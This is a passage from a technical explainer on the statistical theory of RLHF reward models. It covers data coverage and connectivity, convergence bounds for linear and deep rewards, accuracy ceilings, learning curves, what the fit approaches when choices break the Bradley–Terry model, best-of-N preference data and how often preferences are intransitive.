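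When connectivity is near zero, two candidates can agree almost perfectly on the training data but disagree on the test data, so the training data can't be used to tell which is right. In the example with no variation in tone, connectivity is zero for any test set that contains pairs differing in tone. If the class scores each response separately and the test weights responses equally, connectivity is proportional to the spectral gap. For linear rewards, it is the smallest eigenvalue of Σ_test^(−1/2) Σ_train Σ_test^(−1/2).

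If the true reward belongs to the class, Pukdee and colleagues bound the mean squared error in the test gaps by a constant times

(1/connectivity) × (complexity of the reward class + a term that shrinks like 1/√n).

Halving the connectivity doubles the bound. Whether an error reverses a ranking also depends on the size of the true gap. An error of 1.5 can reverse a true gap of 1 but not a gap of 3. Pukdee and colleagues therefore also prove a bound on accuracy, the share of test pairs that the fitted reward ranks correctly. This bound improves as the connectivity and the true gaps, or margins, increase.

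In an experiment on 16 synthetic items, connectivity was 3.3 when losers were drawn uniformly, 0.03 when they came almost entirely from the worst items, and 0.006 when they came from the best. In the last two cases, winners came from a similarly narrow group, so the data contained little about the remaining items. Low connectivity reliably went with poor accuracy, but high connectivity didn't guarantee good accuracy. This is expected of a measure based on the worst pair of candidate rewards, since the true reward may not be among those the data fail to distinguish. In a further experiment, choosing losers to maximise connectivity improved accuracy only when the true gaps were large.

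Pukdee and colleagues also measured connectivity on four real preference datasets. They drew 10,000 pairs from each, computed features with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and fitted a linear reward to these features without changing the language model. They tested every fitted reward on the same UltraFeedback pairs, relabelled by another reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2. HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF emphasise safety, while UltraFeedback covers more general instructions.

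| Training data | Average margin | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

Neither connectivity nor margin size alone predicts how the datasets rank in accuracy. SHP has the highest connectivity but ranks second to UltraFeedback, which Pukdee and colleagues attribute to UltraFeedback's larger margins. SHP has the smallest margins but still ranks above both safety datasets. PKU-SafeRLHF has about a quarter of HH-RLHF's connectivity and slightly smaller margins, yet its accuracy is 0.8 points higher, a difference small enough to be chance.

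This is weak support for the theory. With only four datasets, two factors can explain many different orderings. Also, the table's margins come from the fitted rewards, but the theorem is about the true reward's margins, which nobody can observe for these datasets.

Connectivity should be 1 when training and test comparisons have the same distribution, but it is only 0.0009 between UltraFeedback's training and test sets, and Pukdee and colleagues don't explain why. Sampling noise may be part of the reason, because the smallest eigenvalue of a large matrix is hard to estimate. With 4,096 normally distributed features, 10,000 training pairs and an exact test matrix, noise would reduce connectivity from 1 to about 0.13. The reported value is still more than 100 times smaller, and noise in the test matrix might explain some of that difference.

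The raters for each dataset may also have wanted different things. The theorem assumes that one true reward generated the training choices and defines the correct test answers. Raters who judge safety may prefer responses that the Skywork model scores lower, which would reduce the accuracy of reward models trained on HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF even if the comparisons in those datasets covered the test set perfectly. Labelling the training pairs with the Skywork model too would help to distinguish this explanation from poor connectivity.

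## Does the guarantee hold when the reward model is a neural network?

For a linear reward with d fixed features, the typical error shrinks like √(d/n), where n is the number of comparisons. In practice, developers train the whole network, so the features change and that result doesn't apply. Researchers have proved convergence for neural networks too, but under conditions that large reward models don't meet, so part of the answer has to come from measurements.

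### Counting the candidate rewards

Suppose that the reward class contains M candidates and the true reward is one of them. *Beyond RLHF* proves that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the maximum likelihood estimate satisfies

average squared error in the choice probabilities ≤ 4 log(M/δ)/n.

A short argument gives the same bound. Suppose a wrong candidate gives A a probability q of beating B when the true probability is p. For each record, divide the candidate's probability for the recorded choice by the true probability, and take the square root. The expected value of this root is √(pq) + √((1 − p)(1 − q)), which is at most 1 − (p − q)²/4. Over n independent records, the product of the roots has an expected value of at most e^(−nE/4), where E is the candidate's average squared error. The candidate can have a higher likelihood than the true reward only if the product is at least 1, and by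 Markov's inequality the probability of that is at most e^(−nE/4). Summing over M candidates and setting the total equal to δ gives the bound.

Because this method compares each candidate directly with the truth, it needs far fewer records than the earlier proof. In the example with a million candidate gaps between A and B, getting the fitted gap within 0.1 of the true gap takes about 182,000 records instead of 875 million.

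The bound still depends on the size of the class. A network with 7 billion weights, each stored in 16 bits, has 2^(112 billion) possible settings, so log M is about 78 billion. A squared error in a probability can't exceed 1, so the bound is uninformative until the data exceed 310 billion comparisons. If developers keep the features fixed and fit only 4,096 weights, log M is about 45,000, and 10 million comparisons bring the typical error in the probabilities below 0.14.

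Many settings of a network's weights give almost the same rewards, so they don't all need to be counted separately. A covering number is the smallest number of candidates needed for every reward function in the class to be close to at least one of them. In *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) state their theorems for finite classes and note that covering numbers extend them to infinite classes. They prove that the number of comparisons needed to bring a policy's KL-penalised reward within ε of the best is proportional to log(M/δ)/ε. Their simulations used linear models and six possible actions, so they don't test the theory on neural networks.

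Covering numbers are of limited help because, in the standard bound for deep networks, the logarithm of the covering number still grows at least in proportion to the number of non-zero weights. These bounds also allow for every function the network could express. Training that starts from a pretrained language model may reach only a small part of those functions, which could explain why reward models work with far less data than the bounds require.

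### The cost of large reward gaps

Inverting σ magnifies errors in the choice probabilities most at the largest reward gap, D, where the slope of the curve is σ(D)(1 − σ(D)). Dividing the bound on squared probability errors by the square of this slope gives a bound on squared errors in the gaps. With a million candidates and 95 per cent confidence, the number of comparisons that guarantees a typical gap error of 0.1 is:

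| Largest gap, D | Slope of σ at D | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.105 | 610,000 |
| 5 | 0.0066 | 152 million |
| 10 | 0.000045 | 3.3 trillion |

In the worst case, where all the error falls on pairs with the largest gap, the requirement grows roughly as e^(2D). *Beyond RLHF* omits such constants from its stated rate of 1/n and lists reducing the exponential dependence as future work.

### The rate for deep networks

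Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) prove a convergence rate for deep networks in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, a longer version of their paper discussed earlier. They do not assume that any network reproduces the true reward exactly. They represent each prompt and response by an embedding, a fixed list of d numbers between 0 and 1, and assume that the true reward is a smooth function of it. They let the network grow with the data so that it can approximate the true reward more and more closely.

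Let s measure the smoothness of the true reward, which is roughly the number of bounded derivatives it has. Let α, between 0 and 1, describe how rare lopsided comparisons are: the share of pairs in which one response wins with a probability below t is at most a constant times t^α. The KL divergence between the true and fitted choice probabilities, with its logarithm capped so that a single confident mistake can't make it infinite, is then at most a constant times

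n^(−e) × L × (log n)², where e = (1 + α)s / ((1 + α)s + d),

and L is the number of layers, which must grow at least like log n.

This rate depends mostly on the embedding's dimension. With s = 2 and α = 1, the exponent e is 0.29 for ten dimensions, so ten times as much data cuts the factor n^(−e) by almost half. For 4,096 dimensions, e is 0.00098, and the same increase cuts the factor by only 0.2 per cent. The bound's logarithms at first grow faster than this factor shrinks, so the whole bound starts to fall only beyond about 10^1335 comparisons. An exponent of 0.5 in 4,096 dimensions would require the true reward to have about 2,000 bounded derivatives. Even modest smoothness is a strong assumption, because inserting "not" into a medical instruction can turn good advice into dangerous advice while barely moving the embedding.

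Sun and colleagues score both responses with the same network, so the rate depends on d. It would be worse, with 2d in place of d, if they had treated the two responses as a single input. A true reward that depended on only a few directions in the embedding might be easier to learn, but the theorem doesn't use such structure.

The theorem proves convergence, but it gives no useful rate for embeddings of the usual size. It also bounds only the average error, so when Sun and colleagues convert the result from probabilities into rewards, they claim accuracy only over "a large subset of the embedding space". As before, the conversion divides the error by the slope of σ, so they recommend comparing responses that are fairly close in reward.

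### A term that doesn't shrink with more data

Another approach is to ask whether the network's weights converge to the true ones. Write g for the reward gap r(A) − r(B) that the network computes with weights θ, and let y be 1 if A wins and 0 otherwise. The second derivative of the loss on one record is

σ(g)(1 − σ(g)) ∇g ∇gᵀ + (σ(g) − y) ∇²g,

where ∇g lists how quickly the gap changes with each weight and ∇²g describes how those rates themselves change. The first part is never negative, so it makes the loss curve upwards and helps to pin the weights down. For a linear reward, ∇²g is zero and the other part disappears. For a network it can be negative and cancel the first part.

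Zhu and colleagues handle the extra part by bounding its largest possible size. More data don't reduce that size, so their bound on the error in the weights tends to a positive constant as n grows. This method therefore can't show that the estimate is right in the limit, though it may still be.

*A Tighter Bound for Reward Learning in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) removes the constant. At the true weights, σ(g) is the probability that A wins, so σ(g) − y averages to zero, and the extra part shrinks like 1/√n when averaged over n records. But the proof needs the second derivative at a point between the true and fitted weights, and this point depends on the recorded choices. Chen and colleagues therefore split ∇²g into its value at the true weights, which doesn't depend on the choices, and the difference from that value, which is small if the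 fitted weights are close to the true ones.

The result is a quadratic inequality for the error x:

a₂x² − a₁x + a₀ ≥ 0,

where a₀ shrinks like √(d/n), d is now the number of weights, and a₁ and a₂ approach constants. With a₁ = a₂ = 1 and a₀ = 0.1, the error must be below 0.113 or above 0.887. With 100 times as much data, a₀ is 0.01 and the limits are 0.0101 and 0.990. The inequality alone can't exclude the large error. Chen and colleagues exclude it by requiring all permitted weights to lie so close to zero that no two settings differ by that much. Only the small error remains, and it tends to zero.

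That requirement is severe, because a₂ grows at least in proportion to the number of weights. Suppose a network has 84 weights and every limit on the derivatives of its reward equals 1. Even with the most favourable values for the other constants, the weight vector must then be shorter than 0.00003, so no reward can differ by more than 0.00003 from its value at zero weights. The condition on the weights therefore heavily restricts the complexity of the reward class, although Chen and colleagues say they don't restrict it.

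The theorem also requires the average of ∇g ∇gᵀ over the records, taken at the true weights, to have a positive smallest eigenvalue. This takes at least as many comparisons as weights, or billions for a typical reward model. Some networks can't meet the condition with any amount of data. For example, a learned constant added to the network's output cancels in every comparison, so it never affects g. In a standard transformer, the architecture behind most language models, attention depends on two sets of weights (the queries and the keys) only through their product, so doubling one set and halving the other leaves all rewards unchanged. Comparisons can't determine such weights, although the network's rewards may still converge.

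Chen and colleagues tested their theory on a simulated running robot, using a known reward and a network with 84 weights and no output constant. After training on 100 comparisons, the network was 73.4 per cent accurate. Adding 50 random samples raised accuracy to 77.4 per cent, while adding 50 chosen to increase the smallest eigenvalue instead raised it to 96.4 per cent. The task is tiny and no person supplied a preference, but the large difference suggests that the choice of comparisons can matter far more than their number.

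### What the proofs assume about training

Both *Beyond RLHF* and Chen and colleagues assume that the network can represent the true reward (realisability) and that training reaches the lowest possible loss. Chen and colleagues leave open whether any useful bound holds when the network cannot represent the true reward. Sun and colleagues consider it unrealistic to expect training to reach the lowest loss. They allow a gap, but it must shrink as quickly as the bound. Nobody can check whether it does for a large network, because the network's lowest possible loss is unknown.

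A lower training loss isn't always better in practice, because a large network can memorise the winners in its training data. In their experiments, Sun and colleagues stopped training after three passes without improvement. Stopping early is sensible, but it produces a different estimate from the one in the theorem.

Like the linear bound, these guarantees extend to a policy's new responses only under an additional coverage condition.

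### The highest accuracy a reward model can reach

Developers usually measure a reward model by its accuracy, which is the share of held-out judgements where it gives the winner the higher score. Even the true reward doesn't reach 100 per cent, because raters sometimes pick the worse response. On a pair where A wins with probability p, no model can expect to match more than the larger of p and 1 − p. In the running example, with the three pairs equally frequent, the highest achievable accuracy is

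(0.731 + 0.731 + 0.881)/3 = 78.1 per cent.

Two raters agree with each other less often than the true reward agrees with either of them. On a single pair, they agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², which averages 66.8 per cent here. A reward model can therefore predict raters better than another rater does and be much less accurate than the true reward.

Measured accuracy also understates changes near the ceiling. If a model orders 95 per cent of pairs correctly and its mistakes are spread evenly across the pairs, its measured accuracy is 75.3 per cent, only 2.8 points below a perfect model's.

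The ceiling depends on how much responses differ in quality. Sun and colleagues calculate it for normally distributed rewards. It is 67.5 per cent when the difference between two rewards has a variance of 1, 77.8 per cent at a variance of 4 and 84.3 per cent at 10. (They describe these as variances of a single reward, but recalculating the first figure shows that it is for the variance of the difference, which is twice as large.) Even a perfect reward model would therefore score poorly on a test set of near-ties.

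Accuracy depends only on the order of the rewards, so it can't show whether the gaps between them are the right size. The average loss depends on the gaps too. Its minimum is 0.510 in the running example, but developers don't know the minimum for real data. Collecting several judgements for each pair in a test set would let them estimate the best achievable accuracy and loss.

### Measured learning curves

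An early attempt to measure the effect of more data appears in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). For comparisons of helpfulness, accuracy roughly followed

0.72 + 0.007 log(P/10¹¹) + 0.015 log(D/80,000),

where P is the number of weights in the reward model and D is the number of comparisons. If these are natural logarithms, ten times as much data adds 3.5 percentage points, and a network ten times as large adds 1.6. (With logarithms to base 10, the gains would be 1.5 and 0.7 points.)

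A formula of this kind has no limiting value, so it can't be used to find the accuracy the model is approaching. If the ceiling were 78.1 per cent, as in the running example, the formula with natural logarithms would reach it at about 4.7 million comparisons, so it would have to stop holding by then. The formula also doesn't carry over to other data. On a set of summaries, the curves changed abruptly between networks with a few hundred million weights and networks with a few billion, which made simple predictions difficult.

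*WorldPM* (2025) extends such measurements to about 15 million preferences from public forums and to models with between 1.5 billion and 72 billion weights. It reports that preference modelling follows scaling laws like those of language modelling, where the test loss falls as a power of the amount of data and the size of the model. The results differ by type of test:

| What the test measures | Effect of scale |
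|---|---|
| Spotting deceptive features of a response | Steady improvement with more data and larger models |
| Knowledge with well-defined answers | Improvement emerges in larger models |
| Subjective preferences of a limited number of people or AI systems | No scaling trend |

The flat results on subjective tests have at least two possible explanations. The models may already be near the highest score that noisy labels allow, in which case more data of any kind would hardly help. Or forum users may not prefer the same responses as the people or AI systems that labelled the tests. In that case, more forum data would bring the model closer to forum users' preferences without improving its score, but a modest amount of data from the right raters might help a lot.

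*WorldPM* provides some support for using both kinds of data. It trained large models on forum preferences, then trained them further on preference datasets of 7,000, 100,000 and 800,000 samples. Starting from the forum-trained models broadly improved generalisation across seven benchmarks, with gains of more than 5 per cent on many important subtasks. Some of what the models learned from forum preferences therefore transfers to other raters, even though scale alone didn't improve the subjective scores.

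### Simulated raters with a known reward

With human raters, nobody can compare the fitted reward with the true one. Sun and colleagues therefore treated the scores of existing reward models as the true reward and used the Bradley–Terry formula to generate noisy choices from them. They report more than 12,000 runs, covering six language models, two sets of prompts (helpfulness and harmlessness), several noise levels and dataset sizes, and five repetitions of each combination. They judged each fitted reward by the true score of the response it ranked first among 500.

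Sun and colleagues compared the usual Bradley–Terry fit with a classifier that takes one response at a time and predicts whether it won its comparison. In one series of experiments, they used 5,000, 10,000, 20,000 and 40,000 labels, with 28 to 30 per cent of them contradicting the true order. The classifier did better at every dataset size and improved more consistently as labels were added. In another series, they kept 40,000 labels and varied the share of wrong labels from 5 to 38 per cent. The classifier's performance fell less as that share rose, but the Bradley–Terry fit did better when fewer than 10 per cent of labels were wrong.

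This result is surprising because the simulated raters followed the Bradley–Terry model exactly, so only the Bradley–Terry fit has the true reward as its target. The classifier estimates the log-odds that a response beats a random opponent. In the running example, with all pairs equally frequent, its estimates tend to 1.42, 0 and −1.42. The order is right, but each gap between neighbours is 1.42 instead of 1. So an inconsistent method can do better than a consistent one at 40,000 labels, at least when the goal is to pick the best response, which depends only on the order.

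Sun and colleagues also tested how the choice of pairs affects the fitted rewards when the number of labels stays the same. For each prompt, they ranked ten responses by their true scores. When they compared the two responses in the middle of the ranking, the fitted rewards often failed to pick better responses. Comparing the best response with the worst produced much more useful rewards.

The earlier result that a comparison is most informative when two responses are equally good applies when each response has its own score. If the reward is instead a weight times a feature of the text, the information a comparison provides about the weight is proportional to p(1 − p) times the squared gap in reward, so two equally good responses provide none. The most informative gap is about 2.4, where 92 per cent of raters pick the better response. A gap of 0.2 provides only about 1/44 as much information.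 Comparing the extremes isn't practical, because finding them requires the true reward, but developers can look for pairs that differ more than two random samples do.

### What a flat curve can show

A reward model that is still improving can have an almost flat learning curve. Suppose its accuracy is 5 points below the ceiling at 100,000 comparisons and the shortfall shrinks in proportion to n^(−0.1), where n is the number of comparisons. The shortfall is then 4.0 points at a million comparisons and 3.2 at 10 million. On a test set of 1,000 pairs, the standard error of the accuracy is about 1.3 points, so a developer could easily miss either improvement. Getting within half a point of the ceiling would take 10^15 comparisons.

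If the curve has really levelled off, more data of the same kind no longer improves this measurement with the same network and training method. The model may have reached the true reward, the best approximation the network can express, or the point where training stalls. A larger network or longer training can help distinguish these cases if it lowers the loss on held-out data. Repeated judgements of the same pairs can show how far the accuracy is from its ceiling.

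Even at the accuracy ceiling, models that perform equally well on test data can disagree about new responses, a problem called underspecification. Suppose the true reward is 2 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one, and each pair contains one of each. In 999 of every 1,000 pairs, the correct answer is also the longer one. A model that scores correctness has an accuracy of 88.1 per cent, and a model that gives 2 to the longer answer and 0 to the shorter has 88.0 per cent. The two models disagree on about one pair in a test set of 1,000, but they always disagree when the policy writes a long wrong answer and a short correct one.

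Suppose a network relies on length at first and learns to rely on correctness as the dataset grows. The learning curve would rise by less than a tenth of a point, although the change matters greatly for the policy. The convergence theorems still hold in this example, because 10 million comparisons contain about 10,000 of the exceptional pairs, which is enough to tell the two rewards apart.

Developers can look for this problem by training several networks on the same data from different random starting points and comparing their scores on responses from the new policy. Large disagreements show that the data and the training method don't determine the reward for those responses. Agreement is weaker evidence that the scores are right, because networks that start from the same pretrained model may all rely on response length.

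## What does the fitted reward approach when choices do not follow the Bradley–Terry model?

The convergence results so far assume that some reward reproduces every preference probability through the Bradley–Terry formula. If no reward does, the fitted reward usually still converges as the data grow. But its limit depends on which pairs raters see, and it can rank a response above one that raters usually prefer to it.

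### The closest reward the model allows

Halbert White's *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Misspecified Models* (Econometrica, 1982) covers the case where no distribution in the fitted family matches the one that produced the data. As the sample grows, the maximum likelihood estimate converges to the member of the family with the smallest KL divergence from the true distribution, provided that one member is closer than all the others and some technical conditions hold. *Performance Bounds for Parameter Estimation under Misspecified Models* (2017) also credits Peter Huber, who worked on the problem in 1967. Statisticians call the limit the pseudo-true value, and *The Statistical Compass* (2026) describes it as the real target of the fit when the model is wrong.

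Reward model training averages the KL divergence over the pair-sampling distribution, so a pair that makes up 80 per cent of the comparisons counts eight times as much as one that makes up 10 per cent. These sampling frequencies don't affect the limit if the Bradley–Terry model is correct, because the true reward makes the divergence zero on every pair. If the Bradley–Terry model is wrong, a better fit on one pair can mean a worse fit on another, and the limit then depends on how often each pair is sampled.

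Convergence to a pseudo-true value doesn't make that value a good basis for decisions. In *True and Pseudo-True Parameters*, Andrews, Barnhard and Carlson (2026) show that, in a class of linear estimation problems in economics, a Bayesian decision-maker who updates on the data would end up believing in the pseudo-true value only when starting from special prior beliefs. Small changes to those priors are enough to prevent it.

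### A cycle whose limit depends on the sampling

Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 70 per cent of the time. No set of rewards can reproduce this, because A's reward would have to be above B's, B's above C's and C's above A's.

The model that minimises the loss correctly predicts each response's overall share of wins. If raters see the three pairs equally often, every response wins half of its comparisons, so the model gives all three the same reward. It then predicts 50 per cent for each pair, and its average KL divergence from the true preferences stays at 0.082 however much data developers collect.

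Now let A–B make up 80 per cent of the comparisons and the other two pairs 10 per cent each. C meets A and B equally often, beating A 70 per cent of the time and B 30 per cent, so it still wins half of its comparisons. Its reward must therefore lie midway between theirs. With C at 0, A at x and B at −x, A's share of wins gives

0.8 σ(2x) + 0.1 σ(x) = 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.59,

and x is about 0.34. A ranks above C, although C usually beats it, and C ranks above B, although B usually beats it. By choosing which pair to show most often, developers can put any of the three responses on top:

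| Most frequent pair | Limit for A | Limit for B | Limit for C |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (equal sampling) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A–B (80%) | 0.34 | −0.34 | 0 |
| B–C (80%) | 0 | 0.34 | −0.34 |
| C–A (80%) | −0.34 | 0 | 0.34 |

More data would make developers more confident in the wrong order. With 10,000 records, 80 per cent of them comparing A with B, the estimated gap between A and C is more than six standard errors above zero. The standard error, about 0.05, comes from the sandwich formula, which *The Statistical Compass* recommends as a more reliable measure of uncertainty in misspecified regressions. But a standard error only measures how far the estimate may be from its limit, and here the limit has the wrong sign.

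The sampling also changes as developers train the policy. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024) point out in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* that the reward model's limit depends on the policy that wrote the responses. If developers alternate between training the policy and collecting comparisons of its new responses, the limit can change each round, even if the raters' preferences stay the same.

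### When a Bradley–Terry reward exists

Pukdee and colleagues show that a Bradley–Terry reward exists if and only if each response can be assigned a positive number h such that, for every pair that raters might see, the odds of choosing A over B equal h(A)/h(B). The reward is then log h. Xing states the equivalent condition that the log-odds sum to zero around every closed loop of comparisons. In the cycle above, each log-odds is log(0.7/0.3) = 0.847, so the sum is 2.54.

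Preferences can fail this test without forming a cycle. Suppose that A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, each 70 per cent of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the first two rates imply that A beats C 84.5 per cent of the time. If each pair is sampled equally often, the fitted rewards for A, B and C approach 0.58, 0 and −0.58. These rewards rank the responses correctly, but the model predicts 64 per cent for A over B and for B over C, and 76 per cent for A over C.

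A reward that only has to rank responses correctly exists much more often. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that, without exact ties, some reward agrees with the majority on every pair if and only if the majority preferences contain no cycle. Fitting the Bradley–Terry model doesn't always find such a reward, as an example below shows.

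Pukdee and colleagues also show that a Bradley–Terry reward always exists if developers draw the winner and the loser independently for each prompt. The reward equals log(p₊/p₋), where p₊ and p₋ are the probabilities of drawing the response as a winner and as a loser. For example, suppose developers label every response from a strong language model as the winner and every response from a weak one as the loser. If the strong model writes A 60 per cent of the time and B 40 per cent, and the weak model writes A 20 per cent of the time and B 80 per cent, then A beats B with odds of (0.6 × 0.8)/(0.4 × 0.2) = 6, and the fitted reward gap tends to log 6 ≈ 1.79. The fit is consistent, but the reward it approaches measures how typical a response is of the strong model rather than the weak one, including any habits of style that have nothing to do with quality.

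Independence guarantees a Bradley–Terry reward but isn't necessary for one. Independence clearly fails when developers create the winning response by editing the losing one, and Pukdee and colleagues treat this failure as a warning that the Bradley–Terry model may be wrong for the data.

Their synthetic experiment with 16 items, discussed earlier for the case in which the Bradley–Terry model is correct, also tests where the fit goes when it is wrong. For this they altered the preferences so that no reward could reproduce them, while keeping the closest reward the same:

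| Records | Reward error, model correct | Reward error, model wrong | Probability error, model correct | Probability error, model wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.242 | 0.253 | 0.069 | 0.102 |
| 2,048 | 0.191 | 0.210 | 0.054 | 0.092 |
| 32,768 | 0.102 | 0.103 | 0.029 | 0.072 |
| 131,072 | 0.098 | 0.073 | 0.028 | 0.066 |

The fitted reward approaches the same target whether or not choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, as the theory predicts. When they don't, the average error in the choice probabilities is still 0.066 at the largest sample, more than twice the error when they do. That error was falling slowly, but more data will probably not remove most of it, because the fitted reward is already close to its target. The experiment was designed so that the closest reward was also the original one, but with real data the closest reward may be a bad one.

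### When some differences are harder to notice

Raters' limited attention, which Xing represents by the noise parameter β, is one reason why human choices might not follow the Bradley–Terry model. In his full model,

log-odds of A over B = default + attention × (r\*(A) − r\*(B)),

where the default covers influences such as the order of presentation. The true reward here is the one raters would apply after considering everything relevant. Without a default, equal attention to every pair only rescales the reward. If attention varies between pairs, the log-odds around a loop generally don't add up to zero.

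Xing gives an example in which the fitted reward reverses a ranking even though every majority is correct. The true rewards of A, B and C are 2, 1 and 0. The figures below use a moderate scale at which, as he notes, the reversal still occurs:

| Pair | True gap | Attention | Log-odds | Better response wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A–B | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 59.9% |
| A–C | 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 59.9% |
| B–C | 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 88.1% |

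This could happen if C were a copy of B with a glaring mistake, and A took a different approach that raters had to check carefully. With equal sampling, the fitted rewards tend to 0.98 for A, 1.11 for B and 0 for C. B comes first because the fit then ranks responses by their overall share of wins. B wins 64.1 per cent of its comparisons because it beats C so often, while A wins 59.9 per cent.

Collecting more data with the same mix of pairs won't correct this, but changing the mix can. If A–B made up half of the comparisons and the other pairs a quarter each, the fitted rewards would approach 1.09 for A and 1.00 for B. But developers would have to know which pairs to favour, and they can't work that out from the choices alone.

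Low attention also makes each judgement less informative. Xing derives a lower bound on the number of judgements that any method needs to tell which of two responses is better. If their rewards differ by 2 and the chance of error is at most 5 per cent, the bound rises from 2 judgements when attention is 1 to 82 when attention is 0.1.

### Choosing the best of several responses

Many developers build comparisons by sampling N responses from a language model, selecting the best, and pairing it with a response that wasn't selected. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) works out which reward such data imply, assuming that a hidden reward ranks the responses and that the selector always picks the highest-ranked one.

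The simplest case is one in which developers draw the losing response separately from the same language model. The winner and loser are then independent, so a Bradley–Terry reward exists. Apart from a constant for each prompt, it is

log(probability of being selected as the best of N / probability of being written by the language model).

Suppose the language model writes A, B and C equally often, and their hidden rewards are 2, 1 and 0. The best of N samples is A unless none of them is A, so A is the best with probability 1 − (2/3)^N. C is the best only if all N samples are C. In the remaining cases, B is the best.

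| N | Selected: A, B, C | Fitted rewards: A, B, C | Gap A–B | Gap B–C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 55.6%, 33.3%, 11.1% | 0.51, 0, −1.10 | 0.51 | 1.10 |
| 4 | 80.2%, 18.5%, 1.2% | 0.88, −0.59, −3.30 | 1.47 | 2.71 |

The order of the fitted rewards is correct for both values of N, and Pukdee and colleagues prove that it always is. But the gaps between the fitted rewards depend only on N and on how often the language model writes each response, so they would be the same if the hidden rewards were 100, 1 and 0. The gap between two responses grows with the share of the language model's output that lies between them in quality.

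If the same language model is the reference policy and τ = 1, the best KL-penalised policy produces each response with the same probability as best-of-N selection. It would produce A with a probability of 80.2 per cent after training on the data for N = 4, but 55.6 per cent after training on the data for N = 2, even though the raters' preferences are the same.

In practice, developers usually take the losing response from the same N samples as the winner, either at random or by choosing the worst. The better response then always wins, so every preference probability is 1. If nothing limits the rewards, the loss has no finite minimiser. For a convex class of bounded rewards, Pukdee and colleagues prove that as N grows, the fitted reward's limit as data grows approaches the limit for independently drawn losers. The mean squared difference between the two limits' reward gaps is at most of order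 1/(N − 1) when the loser is chosen at random, and shrinks exponentially in N when the loser is the worst response.

The drawback of a larger N is that responses of middling quality appear in fewer comparisons and connectivity falls. Pukdee and colleagues recommend a large N when labels are scarce and a small N when generating responses is the bottleneck.

### How often real preferences are intransitive

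Cycles are easy to find in preference data, but many are only noise. In the running example, where raters follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly, one judgement of each pair produces a cycle 12.7 per cent of the time. The figure is 25 per cent for three equally good responses and 37 per cent for the systematic 70 per cent cycle.

Most available figures on cyclic preferences are for language models acting as judges. On long answers to questions, *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) found cycles in 4.7 per cent of the triples it tested for GPT-4o, 12.2 per cent for Llama-4 and 15.3 per cent for Gemini-2.5. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) reports a rate of 10.8 per cent for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on two public datasets, after varying the order of the responses. Random choices between closely matched responses could produce rates of this size, but they can't explain the cycles of a judge that always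 gives the same answer when shown the same pair.

Cycles can also appear when a judge switches between several consistent rankings. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) finds that modeling this switching recovers coherent orderings from a language model's apparently incoherent choices. A review, *Models for Paired Comparison Data* (2012), similarly attributes systematic cycles to different qualities deciding different comparisons. For instance, accuracy might decide between A and B, tone between B and C, and length between C and A.

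Xing tested whether human judgements fit the Bradley–Terry model, allowing for noise. He used votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare answers from two language models. After dropping ties and rarely compared pairs, he had 15,001 votes on 74 pairs of models. He split the log-odds of each pair into a part that scores can reproduce and a cyclic remainder, which accounted for 4.2 per cent of the total squared log-odds. In simulations where votes followed the Bradley–Terry model, the cyclic part averaged 2.5 per cent from noise alone and reached the observed figure in only 0.8 per cent of runs.

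The test rejects the Bradley–Terry model, but the misfit is small. After a rough correction for noise, fitting the votes with a single score loses about 0.0013 bits per comparison. Xing proves that, for preferences not too far from even, this loss in nats is one eighth of the average squared cyclic log-odds. The typical cyclic part is therefore about 0.085, which shifts a win rate near 50 per cent by about two percentage points. The evidence against the model also weakens, to a p-value of 0.06, if ties count as half a win for each side. Because these votes combine many prompts and many people, they can't show how often individual raters have cyclic preferences among responses to one prompt.

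Some developers remove cycles from the preference data before fitting. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes human preferences as often intransitive and treats the Bradley–Terry model as a smooth approximation to them. Its pipeline corrects or gives less weight to labels that form cycles and contradict a reference reward model aligned with human judgements. A model trained on the cleaned data approaches the reward that best fits the cleaned preferences, which may differ from the reward that best fits the raters' own preferences.

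### Alternatives and their limits

A general preference model takes both responses as input and directly estimates the probability that raters prefer one to the other. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) describes a version that computes a score s(A, B) for the pair, with s(B, A) = −s(A, B), and converts it to a probability with σ. This version can represent the 70 per cent cycle by setting s(A, B), s(B, C) and s(C, A) each to 0.847.

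If the class of models is rich enough, the estimate converges to p\* on every pair that raters might see. Munos and colleagues point out that this limit doesn't depend on the sampling, although the estimate can still depend on it when data is limited or the network is imperfect. The function is also harder to learn, because it depends on two responses together. In the convergence rate for deep networks discussed earlier, d would become 2d.

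A preference model does not score individual responses, so developers need an objective for the policy other than maximising reward. Munos and colleagues propose the Nash equilibrium, a policy whose responses raters prefer to any other policy's at least half the time. In the 70 per cent cycle, this policy writes A, B and C a third of the time each. By contrast, a policy that maximises the reward fitted mostly to A–B comparisons always writes A, although raters prefer C to A 70 per cent of the time.

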